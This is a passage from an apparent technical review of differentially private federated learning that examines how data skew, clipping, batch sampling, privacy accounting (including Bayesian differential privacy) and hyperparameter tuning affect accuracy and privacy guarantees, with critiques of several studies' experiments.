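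Moderate label skew therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, while extreme skew reduced it severely. Skew also slowed training. On CIFAR-10, the model needed 5 rounds to reach 90% of its best accuracy at a distance of 0, and 15 rounds at 0.9. If every client takes part in every round, training for three times as many rounds requires about 1.7 times as much noise for the same ε, so skew can also increase the noise needed for privacy.

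The main cause is client drift, in which local training moves each client's model towards what suits its own data. Suppose a model has a single weight w, client A's error is w² and client B's is 9(w − 1)². Their combined error is lowest at w = 0.9. If each client trains until it minimises its own error, A returns 0, B returns 1, and the server's average is 0.5. Sending one small gradient step per round would lead to 0.9, but would take many more rounds. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) lists very small local datasets and differences in users or subject matter as further reasons clients' updates diverge.

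Drift is harder to average out when fewer clients participate. In *Understanding Federated Learning from IID to Non-IID dataset* (2025), which also used no noise, accuracy fell from 69% to 55% as label skew increased. Under strong skew, accuracy was significantly lower when only some clients took part in each round.

Clipping adds a second problem when the clients' updates differ in length. Suppose the model is already the best compromise for ten clients, with nine sending an update of +1 and the tenth sending −9. The average is zero, so the model should stay where it is. With a clipping norm of 1, the tenth update becomes −1 and the average becomes +0.8, which moves the model away from the best compromise in the direction of the other nine updates. If all the updates had the same length, clipping would shorten the average without changing its direction. Raising the clipping norm to 9 would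 remove the bias but multiply the noise by nine. *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) analyses this trade-off.

This bias is often smaller than the example suggests. In *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that federated averaging with clipping worked surprisingly well on neural networks even when the clients' data differed substantially. One reason was that the clients' updates became similar in several popular types of network. A practitioner therefore can't infer the clipping bias from label skew alone.

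### Correcting for drift with DP-SCAFFOLD

*Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut, 2022) adapts SCAFFOLD, an existing correction for drift, to private training. Each client runs DP-SGD on its own data, and the unit of privacy is one record. A round of the adapted method, DP-SCAFFOLD, works as follows.

1. The server sends the sampled clients the current model and a vector c, which estimates the average gradient across all clients.
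2. Each client retrieves its own vector cᵢ, the average of the noisy gradients it computed when it last took part.
3. At each local step, the client computes a clipped and noisy gradient, subtracts cᵢ, adds c, and moves the weights against the result.
4. The client updates cᵢ and sends the server the changes in both its weights and cᵢ.

In the example with two clients, A's gradient at w = 0.9 is 1.8 and B's is −1.8, so their average is zero. Local training without a correction immediately moves both clients away from this point. If the corrections are accurate and there is no noise, each client's adjusted gradient is zero, so both stay. The corrections use no extra privacy budget because they are computed from gradients that already contain noise.

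Noble and colleagues proved upper bounds on the remaining error for convex problems, where every local minimum of the error is also a global minimum. The table shows these bounds without constants and logarithms. There are N clients with R records each. In each of T rounds, a fraction q of the clients take part, and each runs k local steps on a fraction b of its records. G measures how much gradients differ between clients, and ς measures how much they vary within a client.

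| Source of error | DP-FedAvg | DP-SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy noise | C√d / (εNR) | The same |
| Random choice of records | ς / √(bR · qN · kT) | The same |
| Differences between clients | G√(1 − q) / √(qNT) + G^(2/3) / T^(2/3) | None |
| Unfinished training | 1/T | 1 / (q^(2/3) · T) |

Halving ε or quadrupling the number of model weights doubles the privacy term. The term also depends on the total number of records, so it is the same for ten hospitals with 10,000 records each as for 100 hospitals with 1,000 each. More local steps shrink the error from the random choice of records but not the error from differences between clients, which is why DP-SCAFFOLD gains more from local training.

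In these limits, the errors from privacy and skew add up, as G does not appear in the privacy term. But the proof assumes that no gradient is longer than the clipping norm, so clipping never introduces bias. Pelikan and colleagues drop that assumption. One term in their error limit is proportional to the variance in the length of the clients' updates, divided by the square of the clipping norm. Halving the clipping norm to reduce noise therefore quadruples this term for the same variance, so the errors from privacy and skew compound. In their analysis, clipping matters most in short training runs, while privacy noise dominates in long ones.

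Noble and colleagues compared DP-SCAFFOLD with DP-FedAvg at three levels of skew on each of three datasets. They used artificial data for 100 clients (ε = 13) and two sets of handwritten character images, one divided among 40 clients (ε = 11.4) and the other among 60 (ε = 7.2). DP-SCAFFOLD clearly outperformed DP-FedAvg when the clients' data differed, and on the artificial data its lead grew with the number of local steps.

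They then fixed ε at 3 and used the most skewed artificial data, which had ten classes. The noise setting was 10, and 5% of the clients took part in each round.

| Local steps per round | Rounds the budget allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 542 | 27.4% |
| 5 | 488 | 45.5% |
| 10 | 428 | 43.5% |
| 20 | 324 | 42.5% |
| 40 | 72 | 21.8% |

With one local step, the model learned too little in each round, and with 40, the budget ran out too early. Using sixteen times as much noise with one local step allowed only four more rounds, and accuracy fell from 27% to 14%. Updates with unlimited noise would reveal nothing, so they should use none of the budget. Because the budget instead runs out after about 546 rounds regardless of the noise, the accounting seems to have been loose. Tighter privacy accounting would probably allow more rounds and might change which number of local steps works best.

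DP-SCAFFOLD suits hospitals better than phones because each client has to store its correction and take part often enough to keep it current. A phone that joins only once or twice cannot do this. The stated ε also holds only against outsiders. Against the server, ε is larger by a factor of about √(N/q), because the server sees individual updates and knows which clients took part. With N = 100 clients and a sampling rate q of 5%, this factor is about 45, so an ε of 3 becomes roughly 134.

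### Experiments that vary ε and skew together

The 2025 conference paper *Harmonizing Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, by Feng, Mohammady and colleagues, tested privacy noise on CIFAR-10 divided evenly among the clients. With Gaussian noise and example-level privacy, accuracy was 70.4% at ε = 2, 71.4% at 4, 71.9% at 6 and 74.2% at 8, compared with 87.1% without noise. Raising ε from 2 to 8 therefore recovered only 3.8 of the 16.7 percentage points lost at ε = 2.

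*LaDP-FL* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2026) varied both noise and skew on the same photographs, with 100 clients. In one setting, almost every client held four of the ten classes. In the other, a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01 made the division extremely uneven. The table shows the accuracy of the standard method, which adds Gaussian noise to the whole local model.

| Clients' data | No noise | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.2 |
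|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes each | 61.3% | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.01 | 45.2% | 17.3% | 15.1% |

Noise removed a larger share of what the model had learned when the clients' data was more skewed. At ε = 0.5, noise lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points with four classes per client and by 28 points under extreme skew, so in percentage points the losses from noise and skew roughly add up. But random guessing would already be right 10% of the time, and the model trained under extreme skew had much less accuracy above that level to lose. Noise removed about half of the first model's accuracy above guessing and nearly 80% of the second's. At ε = 0.2, the shares were 60% and 85%. These shares are more relevant than percentage points to whether the model is still useful.

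These values of ε cover much less than a training run. Li and colleagues calculate by simple addition that the standard method's total ε grows by 3.6 per round at the setting labelled ε = 0.2, which would come to 1,440 over 400 rounds. A tighter privacy accounting method would give a lower total, but the experiment doesn't show what accuracy is possible at a total ε of 0.2. Their own method reached 42.1% and 26.9% accuracy at the setting labelled ε = 0.2 by adding noise only to selected layers, but it sends the other layers without noise, so its stated ε can't cover everything a client sends.

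Other recent experiments found smaller effects:

- In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Federated Learning via Explainable Adaptive Differential Privacy* (2025), skew at ε = 0.5 lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 95.8% to 89.1%, but changed it by less than two points on two other datasets. The skewed version had a number of clients fixed by the number of classes, so part of the drop may have come from a change in the number of clients.
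- In *DPDL* (2026), which tested training without a central server at ε from 0.25 to 8, changing the Dirichlet parameter from 1 to 0.25 cost the proposed method an average of only 1.7 or 1.0 points, depending on how the clients were connected. Neither setting is nearly as skewed as α = 0.01.
- In *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025), which fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B, lower ε and stronger skew both tended to reduce the scores of every method tested.

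Mild skew may even help. In the 2025 thesis *Evaluation of Differential Privacy Mechanisms on Federated Learning*, private models trained with mild skew (α = 0.5) consistently outperformed those trained on evenly mixed data. The proposed explanation is that clients with fewer classes learn them better, which benefits the combined model. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the noise-free baseline, where mild skew made almost no difference. A safer conclusion is that mild skew matters little compared with the choice of ε and the number of clients.

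Accuracy can drop suddenly as ε falls. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a local differential privacy scheme called LDP-FL with 20 clients. The model trained stably at ε = 0.674, but at 0.673 it failed to converge and its error rate was about 88.7%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

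Nothing in the noise itself changes abruptly at that point. LDP-FL gives each weight an allowed range with centre c and half-width r. The client reports one of only two values,

c ± r · (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

with probabilities chosen so that the report is correct on average. At ε = 0.674 the two values lie about 3.08r from the centre, and at 0.673 they lie only 0.14% further away. With 20 clients, the noise in the average is still up to 0.69r, more than two thirds of the half-width. With 10,000 clients it would be at most 0.03r. Training was evidently so close to its limit that a tiny change could tip it over.

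The threshold isn't a general lower limit for ε. The scheme applies ε to a single weight in a single round, so the total ε for the whole model is far higher. The test was also part of a study of malicious clients, and Wang and colleagues don't say whether the threshold applies when all clients are honest. Still, a practitioner who has tested ε = 1 and ε = 0.7 can't assume that accuracy at ε = 0.6 will follow the same trend.

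### Who loses the most accuracy?

Privacy noise usually reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups than for everyone else. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) documented this for DP-SGD and for federated training with DP-FedAvg, on several image and language tasks. It compared accuracy on rare classes and small subgroups with accuracy on the rest of the data. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) reviews such findings and describes the accuracy loss from differential privacy as typically minor but potentially much greater for minorities.

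The averaging formula helps explain why. Suppose 10 clients in a cohort of 1,000 have a rare kind of data. After clipping, they can together move the average by at most 0.01C, while the other 990 can move it by up to 0.99C. The noise added to the average is the same for both groups, so relative to the most each group can contribute, the noise is 99 times as large for the small group. Clipping can make this worse because, once the model fits most clients well, the unusual clients tend to have the longest updates, which clipping shortens the most.

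Average accuracy can barely change while a smaller ε makes a model less fair to some groups. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) tested a method for making federated models treat groups more equally. As ε fell from infinity to 0.05, average accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 82.0%, but the disparity between groups within clients rose from 0.019 to 0.076, and the disparity across the whole federation rose from 0.015 to 0.072. Both were still well below the 0.287 and 0.215 of ordinary federated averaging, which had an average accuracy of 84.8%. In *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025), skewed data also significantly reduced fairness in some of the methods tested.

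The records that Aerni and colleagues found most exposed to membership inference were also mostly unusual. The people who most need the noise may therefore lose the most accuracy from it. If a practitioner lowers ε to protect patients with a rare disease, the model may stop recognising the disease, even though its overall accuracy barely changes.

This gap depends partly on the algorithm. *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, reports that PATE produced smaller gaps than DP-SGD at similar levels of privacy. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data and uses their noisy votes to label examples for a new model. The gap was smallest with an intermediate number of teachers. The survey also describes changes to private training that reduced the gap in experiments, but these don't guarantee that any particular group will keep its accuracy.

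## How much does it help to know the clients' data distribution?

Knowing what the clients' records contain doesn't make a model any more private, because ε is the same for every possible dataset once the sampling rate, noise multiplier and number of steps are fixed. But good choices for those settings depend on a few facts about the data, which the table lists for training that protects single records.

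| Choice | What it depends on | How to make it without seeing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier for a target ε | How many records each client holds | Let each client calculate its own |
| δ | How many records each client holds | Pick a value small enough for the largest plausible client |
| Clipping norm | How long the gradients are | Estimate it privately during training |
| Largest ε that a security target allows | How common the secret is | Plan for every prior an attacker might have |
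| Smallest ε that gives a useful model | Dataset sizes, mix of classes, similarity between clients | Hard to predict without training |

Dataset size causes little trouble, because each client knows how many records it has and a cautious δ requires little extra noise. In Abadi and colleagues' formula, the noise grows with the square root of log(1/δ), so a practitioner who knows nothing about the clients' dataset sizes can use 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁵ and add only about 26% more noise. Accuracy is much harder to predict, so knowing the distribution should help most with that.

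### The FLIP framework

Ahmadi, Behnia and colleagues (2025) argue most directly for using knowledge of the clients' data distribution in *An Interactive Framework for Implementing Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. Their framework, FLIP, puts a human practitioner between the people who set the requirements and the clients who train the model.

The requirements are set either by the clients jointly or by the organisation that runs the federation. For privacy, they can name an attack to prevent instead of a value of ε. For example, a bank's customers may not mind others knowing where they bank, but want their account balances hidden. The practitioner would then aim to prevent reconstruction, which usually takes less noise than preventing membership inference. The requirements also cover the number of clients, the memory of their devices and, if the clients are allowed to share it, the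 distribution of their data.

The practitioner uses these requirements to choose ε, δ, a batch size and a privacy accountant, and sends these choices to the clients. Each client runs a program called the privacy engine, which calculates how much noise to add. The client adds the noise itself, so it doesn't have to trust the server. The suggested δ, one divided by the client's number of records, is too large for a meaningful guarantee, but the experiments used smaller values.

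The privacy engine also warns a client when the required accuracy is out of reach at the chosen ε, usually because the client has too few records. The client can then add data, or use more memory to switch to an accountant that requires less noise. Such a warning would be useful to a practitioner who can't see the data, but Ahmadi and colleagues don't explain how the engine would predict accuracy, and they didn't test the warning.

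They claim that a model trained on evenly distributed data is generally more accurate and can tolerate a lower ε. A practitioner who knew that the data was evenly distributed could therefore promise stronger privacy. They also suggest choosing clients with more evenly distributed data for each round, but did not test this.

### How much more noise does a small client need?

To test the framework, Ahmadi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 109 million weights, on three tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. QQP (about 364,000 training examples) involves deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, QNLI (about 105,000) whether a sentence answers a question, and SST-2 (about 67,000) whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

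Four simulated clients trained for five rounds with batches of 550 and a clipping norm of 3. The researchers divided each training set among them in four ways: equally, in the ratio 1:2:3:4, in the ratio 1:4:9:16, and exponentially, with each client holding about 2.7 times as many examples as the one before. They set ε to 6 or 10, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for SST-2 and 10⁻⁶ for the two larger datasets.

The table shows the noise multipliers calculated for clients of different sizes on SST-2. The Rényi accountant assumes that each example enters a batch independently, so batch sizes vary. The other accountant assumes that every batch has exactly 550 examples.

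| Examples held by the client | Share of them in one batch | Rényi, ε = 10 | Rényi, ε = 6 | Fixed-size, ε = 10 | Fixed-size, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,159 | 25% | 2.77 | 3.84 | 4.90 | 6.45 |
| 5,869 | 9% | 1.68 | 2.27 | 3.03 | 3.74 |
| 16,837 (equal split) | 3% | 1.15 | 1.45 | 2.19 | 2.56 |
| 43,368 | 1% | 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.83 | 2.02 |

At ε = 10 with the Rényi accountant, the smallest client needs 2.4 times as much noise as a client in the equal split. In Abadi and colleagues' formula, the noise multiplier is proportional to the sampling rate q times the square root of the number of steps T. A client with N records and batches of b records has a sampling rate of b/N and takes N/b steps per pass. For a fixed number of passes, the noise multiplier is therefore proportional to √(b/N), so a client with four times as many records needs half as much noise. For the smallest client, this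 rule predicts a ratio of 2.8, compared with 2.4 from the accountant. The rule is less accurate for large clients because the formula fails when the noise multiplier is close to 1 or below.

*Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao, 2024) points out that dataset size has little effect on the total noise in a client's update. A client with four times as many records adds half as much noise at each step but takes four times as many steps per pass. Independent noise from four times as many steps adds up to twice as much, so the two effects cancel. The larger client still has an advantage because its extra steps can move the model up to four times as far in a useful direction with the same total noise.

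If all clients use the same noise multiplier, those with small datasets get a weaker privacy guarantee than promised, as the geriatric centre did in Tertulino and Alencar's simulation. The practitioner can prevent this without learning the clients' dataset sizes. In FLIP and in the method of Malekmohammadi and colleagues, each client calculates its own noise using only its own dataset size and the settings it receives.

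The small clients' extra noise also affects the shared model less than the table suggests. Federated averaging weights each client by its number of examples, so the smallest client in the exponential split contributes only 3% of the average. With the multipliers for ε = 10 and the Rényi accountant, the noise in the weighted average is about 19% higher than with an equal split of the data. If all four clients had equal weight, it would be 55% higher.

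### Why fixed-size batches seem to need twice the noise

Ahmadi and colleagues recommend fixed-size batches for phones and other devices with little memory. At every step, the client draws exactly b examples without replacement, which is the same as shuffling the whole dataset and taking the first b. They took the privacy accountant from *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches* (Birrell, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024), whose four authors also worked on FLIP.

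Birrell and colleagues measured memory use while training an image classifier with batches of 120. It stayed at 14,826 MB with fixed-size batches but varied between 7,984 and 23,280 MB when each example entered the batch independently. An unusually large batch could crash a small device and exclude its owner's data from training. Opacus has a tool for this problem that separates the batch used in the privacy calculation from the number of examples held in memory at once, but fixed-size batches don't need it.

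At the same ε, the fixed-size noise multipliers in the table are 1.7 to 2 times as large as the Rényi ones, mainly because of the adjacency rule. Under add-or-remove adjacency with independent sampling, removing an example only deletes one term from the batch's sum. A fixed-size batch has to stay full, so another example replaces the missing one. The sum can then change by twice the clipping norm, and hiding that change takes twice the noise. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) doubles the noise for fixed-size batches for the same reason.

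Under replace-one adjacency, one example replaces another however the client forms its batches. Fixed-size batches and independent sampling then need almost the same noise, with independent sampling needing slightly less. The fixed-size multipliers in the table already guarantee the stated ε under both adjacency rules, whereas the Rényi multipliers would have to roughly double. A practitioner who needs a replace-one guarantee, for instance to hide a diagnosis, can therefore fix the batch size while adding almost no noise.

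Training with fixed-size batches may produce a more accurate model at the same noise level. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with a noise multiplier of 6, Birrell and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 63.9% over five runs, compared with 61.6% for independent sampling. They suggest that the gradients vary less from step to step when every batch has the same number of examples. Practitioners can calculate the privacy guarantee for fixed-size sampling under replace-one adjacency with JAX Privacy's *jax_privacy.accounting.fixed_dpsgd_event*.

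These results apply to batches drawn without replacement. Some developers draw with replacement instead, to balance rare and common classes or to favour certain clients. Birrell and colleagues show that this can be much less private with large batches, because one example may appear several times in a batch and contribute too much for the noise to hide. A practitioner who knows the class mix and wants to balance the classes this way has to use smaller batches.

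### Can evenly distributed data tolerate a lower epsilon?

The table averages the accuracies that Ahmadi and colleagues report for the three tasks.

| Division of the data | No noise | Rényi, ε = 10 | Rényi, ε = 6 | Fixed-size, ε = 10 | Fixed-size, ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 88.7% | 88.0% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| 1:2:3:4 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| 1:4:9:16 | 89.7% | 88.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
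| Exponential | 89.3% | 87.7% | 88.7% | 86.3% | 85.3% |

The evidence for the claim is strongest with the fixed-size accountant at ε = 6, the setting with the most noise. The equal division was one or two points more accurate there than the uneven ones on every task, except that the exponential division tied with it on SST-2. The equal division at ε = 6 was also about as accurate as the uneven ones at ε = 10, so evenly divided data did allow a lower ε in this setting.

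With the Rényi accountant, the advantage disappeared. At ε = 6, the exponential division matched the equal one on SST-2 and beat it by one point on QQP and two on QNLI. At ε = 10, two of the three uneven divisions had a higher average than the equal one. The choice of accountant, and the noise that went with it, mattered more than the division of the data, making a difference of about two points on average at ε = 6.

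Differences this small could easily be chance. On QNLI with the exponential division and the Rényi accountant, accuracy was 85% at ε = 10 but 88% at ε = 6, even though the second model had more noise. This three-point gap is larger than any advantage the equal division had at the same ε with the same accountant. The study reports one figure per setting, without repeated runs. Each figure is the highest accuracy from any of the five rounds, which can hide a later decline. Ahmadi and colleagues mention that accuracy with the fixed-size accountant may fall in the later rounds.

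The experiments varied only the number of examples each client held. This quantity skew usually matters much less than label skew, so the small differences here are not evidence that a practitioner can ignore the distribution when, for example, one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly. They also don't support FLIP's broader claim about data that differs in kind.

The researchers also fixed ε at 6 and 10 in advance instead of deriving it from an attack they wanted to prevent. The experiments therefore leave out the step in FLIP where a practitioner turns requirements into a budget, and they don't show that either value would meet a realistic target.

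A more serious problem is how the clients added the noise. FLIP's clients are supposed to run DP-SGD, which adds noise at every step, but according to the description of the experiments, they added it after each round. With SST-2 divided equally, one pass over a client's data takes about 31 steps, so DP-SGD would add noise about 31 times per pass. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the privacy calculation normally has to cover every local step, even if the client releases only the final result. An example used in an early step can change all the later gradients in that round, so clipping each gradient does not limit the example's total influence to the clipping norm.

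The values of ε in the accuracy table may therefore not describe the models that were trained. The calculated noise also seems too high for five rounds. For the client with 2,159 examples, a noise multiplier of 2.77 at ε = 10 would suit closer to a hundred passes over the data than five. The paper doesn't give the number of passes per round, but if there was only one, ordinary DP-SGD with that much noise would have an ε of about 2. These accuracies are not a reliable guide to what BERT can achieve at ε = 6.

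Even without these problems, the experiments would not measure the value of knowing the distribution. They compare federations with different data, but every run used the same batch size, clipping norm and pair of budgets, so they don't show what a practitioner would gain by choosing these settings to suit a known distribution. Ahmadi and colleagues say that the accuracy loss can shrink from 5% to 2% when the practitioner enforces good parameters and a good data distribution. Most practitioners can't control how data is distributed among clients, such as how patients are distributed among hospitals.

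### Using the distribution to state a smaller epsilon

Another approach changes the privacy guarantee. Ordinary differential privacy must hide every conceivable record, including ones that would never occur. Triastcyn and Faltings (2019), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning*, argue that a collection of MRI scans is very unlikely to contain a picture of a car, so there is little reason to measure privacy by how well the noise would hide one. They propose Bayesian differential privacy, which protects a record drawn at random from the same distribution as the rest of the data.

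Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record x′, drawn from a distribution μ. For a training result w, the privacy loss is the logarithm of p(w | D)/p(w | D′), where p is the probability density of that result. The stronger of two versions of the definition requires

Pr[privacy loss ≥ ε_μ] ≤ δ_μ,

where the probability covers both the random noise and the random choice of x′. In ordinary differential privacy, the guarantee has to hold separately for every possible x′. The Bayesian version can leave the rarest records out of ε_μ and count them in δ_μ, so a failure may now be due to an unusual person as well as unlucky noise.

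The stated budget can be smaller because most records have less influence than clipping allows. For example, in one release with Gaussian noise, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a record whose gradient is as long as the clipping norm has an ε of about 4.4. A record whose gradient is a quarter as long has an ε of about 0.9. An ordinary accountant has to give 4.4, but a Bayesian accountant can give a value close to 0.9 if nearly all records have the shorter gradients. If every record's gradient reached the clipping norm, the Bayesian accountant would give the same result as the moments accountant.

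The practitioner doesn't have to know μ in advance, since the accountant estimates the privacy loss from a sample of gradients. It is designed to err on the high side to avoid underestimating the loss. Triastcyn and Faltings give the example of a sample of 100 zeros from a population in which 1% of values are ones. A simple average would put the share of ones at zero. Their estimator has a chosen probability of being too low, which they set to 10⁻¹⁵ in their experiments and add to δ_μ. At that setting, it would put the share at about 29%.

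On standard image datasets, the Bayesian ε was much smaller than the ordinary ε. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 73% accuracy, it was 0.76 instead of 8.0. For handwritten digits, it was 0.95 instead of 2.2. The experiments used δ_μ = 10⁻¹⁰, which means that at most one record in 100,000 from the assumed distribution can have a failure probability above 10⁻⁵.

In *Federated Learning with Bayesian Differential Privacy*, Triastcyn and Faltings (2019) applied the same idea to whole clients. They divided images of handwritten digits among clients, 600 each, either at random or so that each client had at most two different digits.

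| Clients | δ | Ordinary ε, skewed data | Bayesian ε, skewed data | Bayesian ε, evenly mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With this definition, the clients' distribution affects the stated guarantee. When clients have similar data, their updates are similar too, so removing one client changes the average less. With 100 clients, the Bayesian ε was twice as large for skewed data as for evenly mixed data. There are only 45 possible pairs of digits, so some clients may have been easy to recognise from their updates.

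Models trained to a Bayesian budget were also more accurate than those trained to an ordinary one, at 88% compared with 78% for 100 clients with skewed data. Both methods used the same noise, but in some cases the researchers stopped the ordinary training early to stay within its budget. The extra accuracy came from training longer under a weaker privacy guarantee, so a practitioner who has promised an ordinary ε can't get it.

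### What if the assumed distribution is wrong?

A Bayesian guarantee can fail when new data differs from the sample. Suppose a practitioner estimates the privacy loss using only adult patients, whose gradients are about a quarter of the clipping norm, and the federation then admits a children's hospital whose records produce gradients four times as long. In the example of a single release, the new patients would have an ε of 4.4, but the practitioner would still report 0.9. Triastcyn and Faltings acknowledge that their method may underestimate the privacy loss if the distribution changes over time.

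Even when the assumed distribution is correct, the guarantee is weakest for people with unusual records, who are often the most exposed to membership inference. A patient with a rare disease may be among the few whom the guarantee can exclude under δ_μ. The formulas that turn a security target into ε also assume that the limit holds for every record, so a practitioner can't put a Bayesian ε of 0.76 into them and promise the result to every patient.

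A privacy guarantee that assumes a data distribution can be more wrong the further that distribution is from the true one. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), some methods that assume a distribution limit the resulting error by an amount that depends on the Wasserstein distance between the assumed and true distributions. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A practitioner who can't see the clients' data can't calculate it.

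In a federation, ordinary client-level privacy also protects each record a client holds at least as strongly as it protects the client. The Bayesian version does not, so the practitioner has to calculate a separate guarantee for records. The accountant also calculates the Bayesian ε from private gradients, so publishing it may reveal something about them. Triastcyn and Faltings compared the distances between gradients inside and outside the training set and found no statistically significant difference. They take this as a sign that the leak is minimal in practice, but it doesn't prove that publishing ε is safe.

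They recommend reporting two values of ε, which avoids most of the danger. Both accountants can run on the same training with the same noise, so the practitioner can report an ordinary ε that covers everyone and a Bayesian ε for typical records. For their CIFAR-10 model, these would be 8.0 and 0.76. The practitioner should still choose the noise to meet the ordinary target, because lowering the noise until the Bayesian ε reaches the target would weaken the protection of everyone whose records are unusual.

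### Has anyone compared informed and uninformed choices?

No published study appears to have given two practitioners the same clients, told only one about the data, and compared the budgets they chose. The closest comparison, in the federated experiments of Triastcyn and Faltings, concerns only dataset size. In one version, the server told every client the federation's total number of records, while in the other each client knew only its own number. The stated ε grew faster in the second version in every setting tested, because a client that knows of only 600 records must assume that each one matters a great deal.

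That result overstates the value of the information. The smaller ε in the informed version limits only what the shared model reveals, so someone who sees a client's individual updates can learn more than that ε suggests. The uninformed version also limits what those updates reveal. Part of the difference between the two versions therefore comes from whether the server is trusted, and revealing the total to the clients would not remove it. In a small federation, the total may also be sensitive, since two hospitals that know it can each work out the other's size.

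Information other than the clients' data distribution can clearly improve training. In *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026), the server took clients' different privacy budgets (their values of ε) into account when selecting them. This improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 10% when many budgets were small, and by about 4% when most were larger.

A direct test of how much this information helps would be fairly easy to simulate. Two practitioners would receive the same limit on attack success and the same required accuracy, but only one would receive each client's dataset size and class mix. Both would choose ε, the clipping norm and the number of rounds before training. The test would have to include label skew, where the information is most likely to matter, and repeat each run often enough to detect differences of one or two points. It would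 also have to count the privacy loss from sharing the information, because a list of how many patients at each hospital have each diagnosis can reveal something about those patients before training begins.

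## How can the practitioner learn about the data without breaking the guarantee?

Any setting that a practitioner chooses by looking at the clients' data can reveal something about that data. Even a single number, such as a learning rate or a clipping norm, can let an attacker who knows how it was chosen infer something about the data. The privacy guarantee therefore has to cover the choice of settings as well as the training, unless that choice uses no private data.

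Papernot and Steinke (2021) built a small example of this leak in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*. They trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial points and varied the penalty for misclassifying a point. Raising the penalty made the classifier less accurate. They then added eight outliers to one of the two classes, and accuracy now peaked at a penalty of about 8. Anyone who learns that the practitioner chose a penalty of 8 can infer that the outliers were in the data. This effect took eight outliers among 48 points, so a single record in a large dataset will seldom shift a setting visibly. But all eight outliers could belong to one client, and client-level privacy is supposed to hide that client.

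Practitioners often tune the settings without noise and then train once with noise, but the ε of the final run does not measure what the tuning revealed about the data.

### Probes that nobody counts

*Fed-IGTD* (Chushig-Muzo, Milara and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers on tabular data converted into images, with client-level privacy. Five simulated clients took part in all 15 training rounds. To set the clipping norm, the study first ran three rounds without noise and took the median length of the clients' updates. The reported ε covers only the 15 training rounds, not the three noiseless ones.

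The short probe releases results without noise, so no finite ε covers the probe and the longer run together. With an odd number of updates, the median length is the exact length of one client's update. In a real federation, the clients would also receive the noise-free models from those three rounds. Each client must report the exact minimum and maximum of every feature, and in a hospital the highest blood-sugar reading is one patient's value. Chushig-Muzo and colleagues call the probe non-private, and they exposed nobody because they used public datasets. A hospital consortium that copied the procedure and quoted the resulting ε would be claiming a guarantee it did not provide.

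Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) say in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that Google's published guarantees for its keyboard models also don't account for "modest" tuning.

A practitioner can preserve the guarantee by adding noise to every tuning run and counting each run toward the total ε, but this requires more noise per run. Trying every combination of five client learning rates and five server learning rates takes 25 runs. If every client takes part in every round, each run needs five times as much noise as a single run would for the same total ε. A federation with many clients can instead set some aside for tuning and train on the others. Each client's data then enters only one stage, so the two stages don't have to share a privacy budget. A federation of ten hospitals can hardly spare any clients for tuning, so its practitioner needs a way to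 learn about the data that uses less of the privacy budget.

### Adaptive clipping

The clipping norm is particularly hard to guess. *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues, 2019) reports typical update lengths from 0.22 to 135 across six federated tasks, a 600-fold range. The paper's method adjusts the norm during training, using one extra bit from each client.

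1. The server sends the sampled clients the current model and the current clipping norm C.
2. Each client trains, measures its update and clips it to C. It sends the clipped update and a bit, which is 1 if the update was no longer than C to begin with and 0 if it was longer.
3. The server adds up the bits, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_b, and divides by the number of clients m. The result, b̃, estimates the fraction of updates that fit within C.
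4. The server compares b̃ with a target fraction γ and changes the norm:

C ← C · exp(−η(b̃ − γ)).

With γ = 0.5, the clipping norm moves towards the median length of the updates. The constant η sets how fast it moves, and Andrew and colleagues use 0.2. If 80% of the updates are no longer than the norm, the norm falls by about 6% in that round. If all of them are longer, it rises by about 10%, and at that rate it grows tenfold in 23 rounds. The practitioner can therefore start with a very low norm, such as 0.1. Starting too high is riskier because the noise is proportional to the norm and may overwhelm the model in the early rounds.

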